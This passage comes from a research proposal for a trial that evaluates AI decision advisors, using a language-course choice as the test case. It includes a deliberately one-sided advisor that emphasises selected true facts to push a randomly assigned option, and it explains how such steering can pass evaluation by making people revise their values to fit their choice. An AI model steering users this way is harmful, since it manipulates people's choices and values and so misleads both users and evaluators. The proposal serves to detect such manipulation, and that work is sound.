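2. A separate research team records how important each attribute is to each person, with the same questionnaire in every group. The advisor never sees the answers.
3. A computer assigns people at random to a balanced advisor, a one-sided advisor or no advisor. People without an advisor spend the same time with the factsheet.
4. Everyone takes a knowledge test, with separate scores for the benefits and drawbacks of each version.
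5. Everyone chooses a version, completes the DCS and starts the course.
6. The research team records people's values again with the original questionnaire.
7. The team asks about regret and well-being when the course ends and again three months later.

The factsheet comes before the values questionnaire so that people know what they are rating. Rating the attributes may itself help them decide, which would make the group without an advisor do better than ordinary users. But every group answers the same questions, so this can't create a false difference between them, as it could have in the donation experiment. Researchers could also give everyone a second values exercise to identify people whose values are too unsettled to favour either version.

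For each person in the one-sided group, the computer would also choose at random which version the advisor promotes. The advisor would say nothing false but would select and emphasise facts that favour that version. Without steering, about half the group would choose the promoted version, so any excess over half would show how strongly the advisor steered people. Random selection would also prevent the advisor from raising concordance just by pushing everyone towards the more suitable option.

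Suppose that 80 of every 100 people without an advisor choose the version their earlier values favour. In the group with a one-sided advisor, the promoted version suits 50 of every 100 people and conflicts with the values of the other 50. If all of the first 50 choose it, along with 30 of the others, only 70 choices match the values people recorded before the chat. That is 10 fewer than without an advisor, so the advisor would seem harmful. But if those 30 then change their ratings to fit their choice, all 100 choices will match the values recorded afterwards, and the advisor would seem perfect.

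The table sets out what each measure might show, compared with having no advisor. The trial would test these predictions.

| Measure | Balanced advisor | One-sided advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Higher for both versions | Higher for the promoted version's benefits, not its drawbacks |
| Match with values from before the chat | Higher | Lower |
| Match with values from after the choice | Higher | Higher |
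| Decisional conflict | Lower, except for certainty when the choice is close | Lower, including certainty |
| Regret | Slightly lower | Lower if the reasons persuade people, higher if the course disappoints them |

If a measure improved as much with the one-sided advisor as with the balanced one, evaluators could not use it alone to judge an AI advisor. If only the match between people's choices and their earlier values revealed the steering, evaluators would need to record those values before the advice in every trial.

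Deceiving participants raises an ethical problem even with a language course. Akbulut and colleagues told everyone at the end which version of the model they had used and let them withdraw their data. Here, that debriefing would have to wait until after the last regret questionnaire, because people who learn that an advisor was pushing them may regret a choice they had been happy with. Researchers could reduce the deception by saying in the consent form that some advisors may favour one version of the course. They could also let participants switch versions at any time, which would provide evidence of regret, and offer everyone the other version for free afterwards.

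This trial would also need a pilot, because a balanced advisor may not behave as its designers intend. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes made conversations more emotional, and they rewrote its instructions. Researchers would need to check the balanced advisor for uneven descriptions and selective evidence, which tests of the model alone can reveal.

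### How many people the trial needs

The main outcome would be the share of people whose choice goes against the values they recorded before the chat. A useful target is a fall from 20 to 16 percent, since four percentage points was the average benefit of explicit values exercises in Witteman and colleagues' review. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

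Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1344) ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,440 people per group. Three groups would need about 4,330 people with complete answers. If the researchers compare each advisor with no advisor and halve the significance level to account for the two tests, they need about 1,750 per group.

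The one-sided advisor's effect should be easier to detect. In the example above, that advisor raised the share of mismatches from 20 to 30 percent, and by the same formula, detecting that difference takes about 290 people per group. Researchers could therefore test whether their measures detect an obviously bad advisor before paying for a larger trial that might show that a good one helps.

Errors in recording people's values would increase the number of participants a trial needs. If the questionnaire recorded one in ten matches as mismatches, and one in ten mismatches as matches, a true fall in the mismatch rate from 20 to 16 percent would appear as a fall from 26 to 22.8 percent. The trial would then need about 2,820 people per group. A more reliable questionnaire could therefore save more money than cheaper recruitment.

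Even the large trial would probably be too small to detect the drop in regret from better-matched choices. If regret scores vary as much as they did in the Canadian clinics, a trial with 1,440 people per group could detect an average difference of at least about 1.6 points. But if each person whose choice becomes well matched has 15 points less regret, as assumed earlier, four more such people in every 100 would lower the average by only 0.6 points. Detecting that would take about 10,000 people per group, plus more to make up for those who don't answer months later. The regret questionnaire would still be worth including, because it could show whether a one-sided advisor lowers regret substantially while making choices fit people's earlier values less well.

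### Learning or steering

A person's values may change during the conversation for good reasons, and the trial would then wrongly count an improved choice as a mismatch. Ruth might have given recovery a low rating because she imagined a few days on the sofa. If an advisor tells her truthfully that she will depend on her daughter for weeks, she may raise the rating and choose exercise. Her later values would be a better guide to what suits her.

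Sharma and colleagues define values as lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than preferences about a single case. Ruth may care about her independence throughout and change her rating of recovery only because she has learned how it would affect that independence. Anthropic's summary of the study describes a more worrying case, in which an AI tells someone to put protecting herself above communicating with her partner. This may displace values she really holds. A trial could record both general principles and attribute ratings. A short chat about a language course should have little effect on the principles, so a large change in them would be a warning sign.

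Randomly choosing which course the advisor promotes gives a more direct test. Suppose the importance of flexible hours rises by 1.5 points on average when the advisor promotes the online course, and falls by 0.5 points when it promotes the evening class. Because the facts about the courses are the same in both cases, the 2-point gap is the effect of steering, 1 point in each direction. The remaining 0.5-point rise occurs whichever course the advisor promotes and could reflect learning.

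It could also reflect a bias the advisor has in both cases. If a model tends to praise independence whatever its instructions, it might make flexible hours seem more important to everyone. Comparisons with the group that has no advisor, and with a second balanced advisor built on a different model, would help to detect such a bias. If people's values moved in the same direction with both models, and those whose values moved most had also corrected the most mistakes on the knowledge test, learning would be the more plausible explanation. Agreement between the models would not prove that people had learned, though, because both models could share a bias.

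Researchers could also give everyone the strongest case for the version they rejected, then ask about their values again. A change in values that depended on hearing one side should shrink, while one that came from correcting a mistake should mostly last. Researchers would have to do this after the choice and the second values questionnaire to avoid spoiling the earlier comparison, but by then some people would defend their choice whatever they heard. Giving half the participants the extra arguments before they choose would avoid this problem but require a larger trial.

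Under these tests, a person can change her mind without learning a new fact and not have been manipulated. A friend or an AI advisor might ask Ruth whether she really wants to arrange the next ten years around avoiding one bad month, and the question could rightly change what she cares about. Evaluators can check whether the AI would question surgery just as searchingly if she were leaning toward it, and whether she had a fair chance to disagree.
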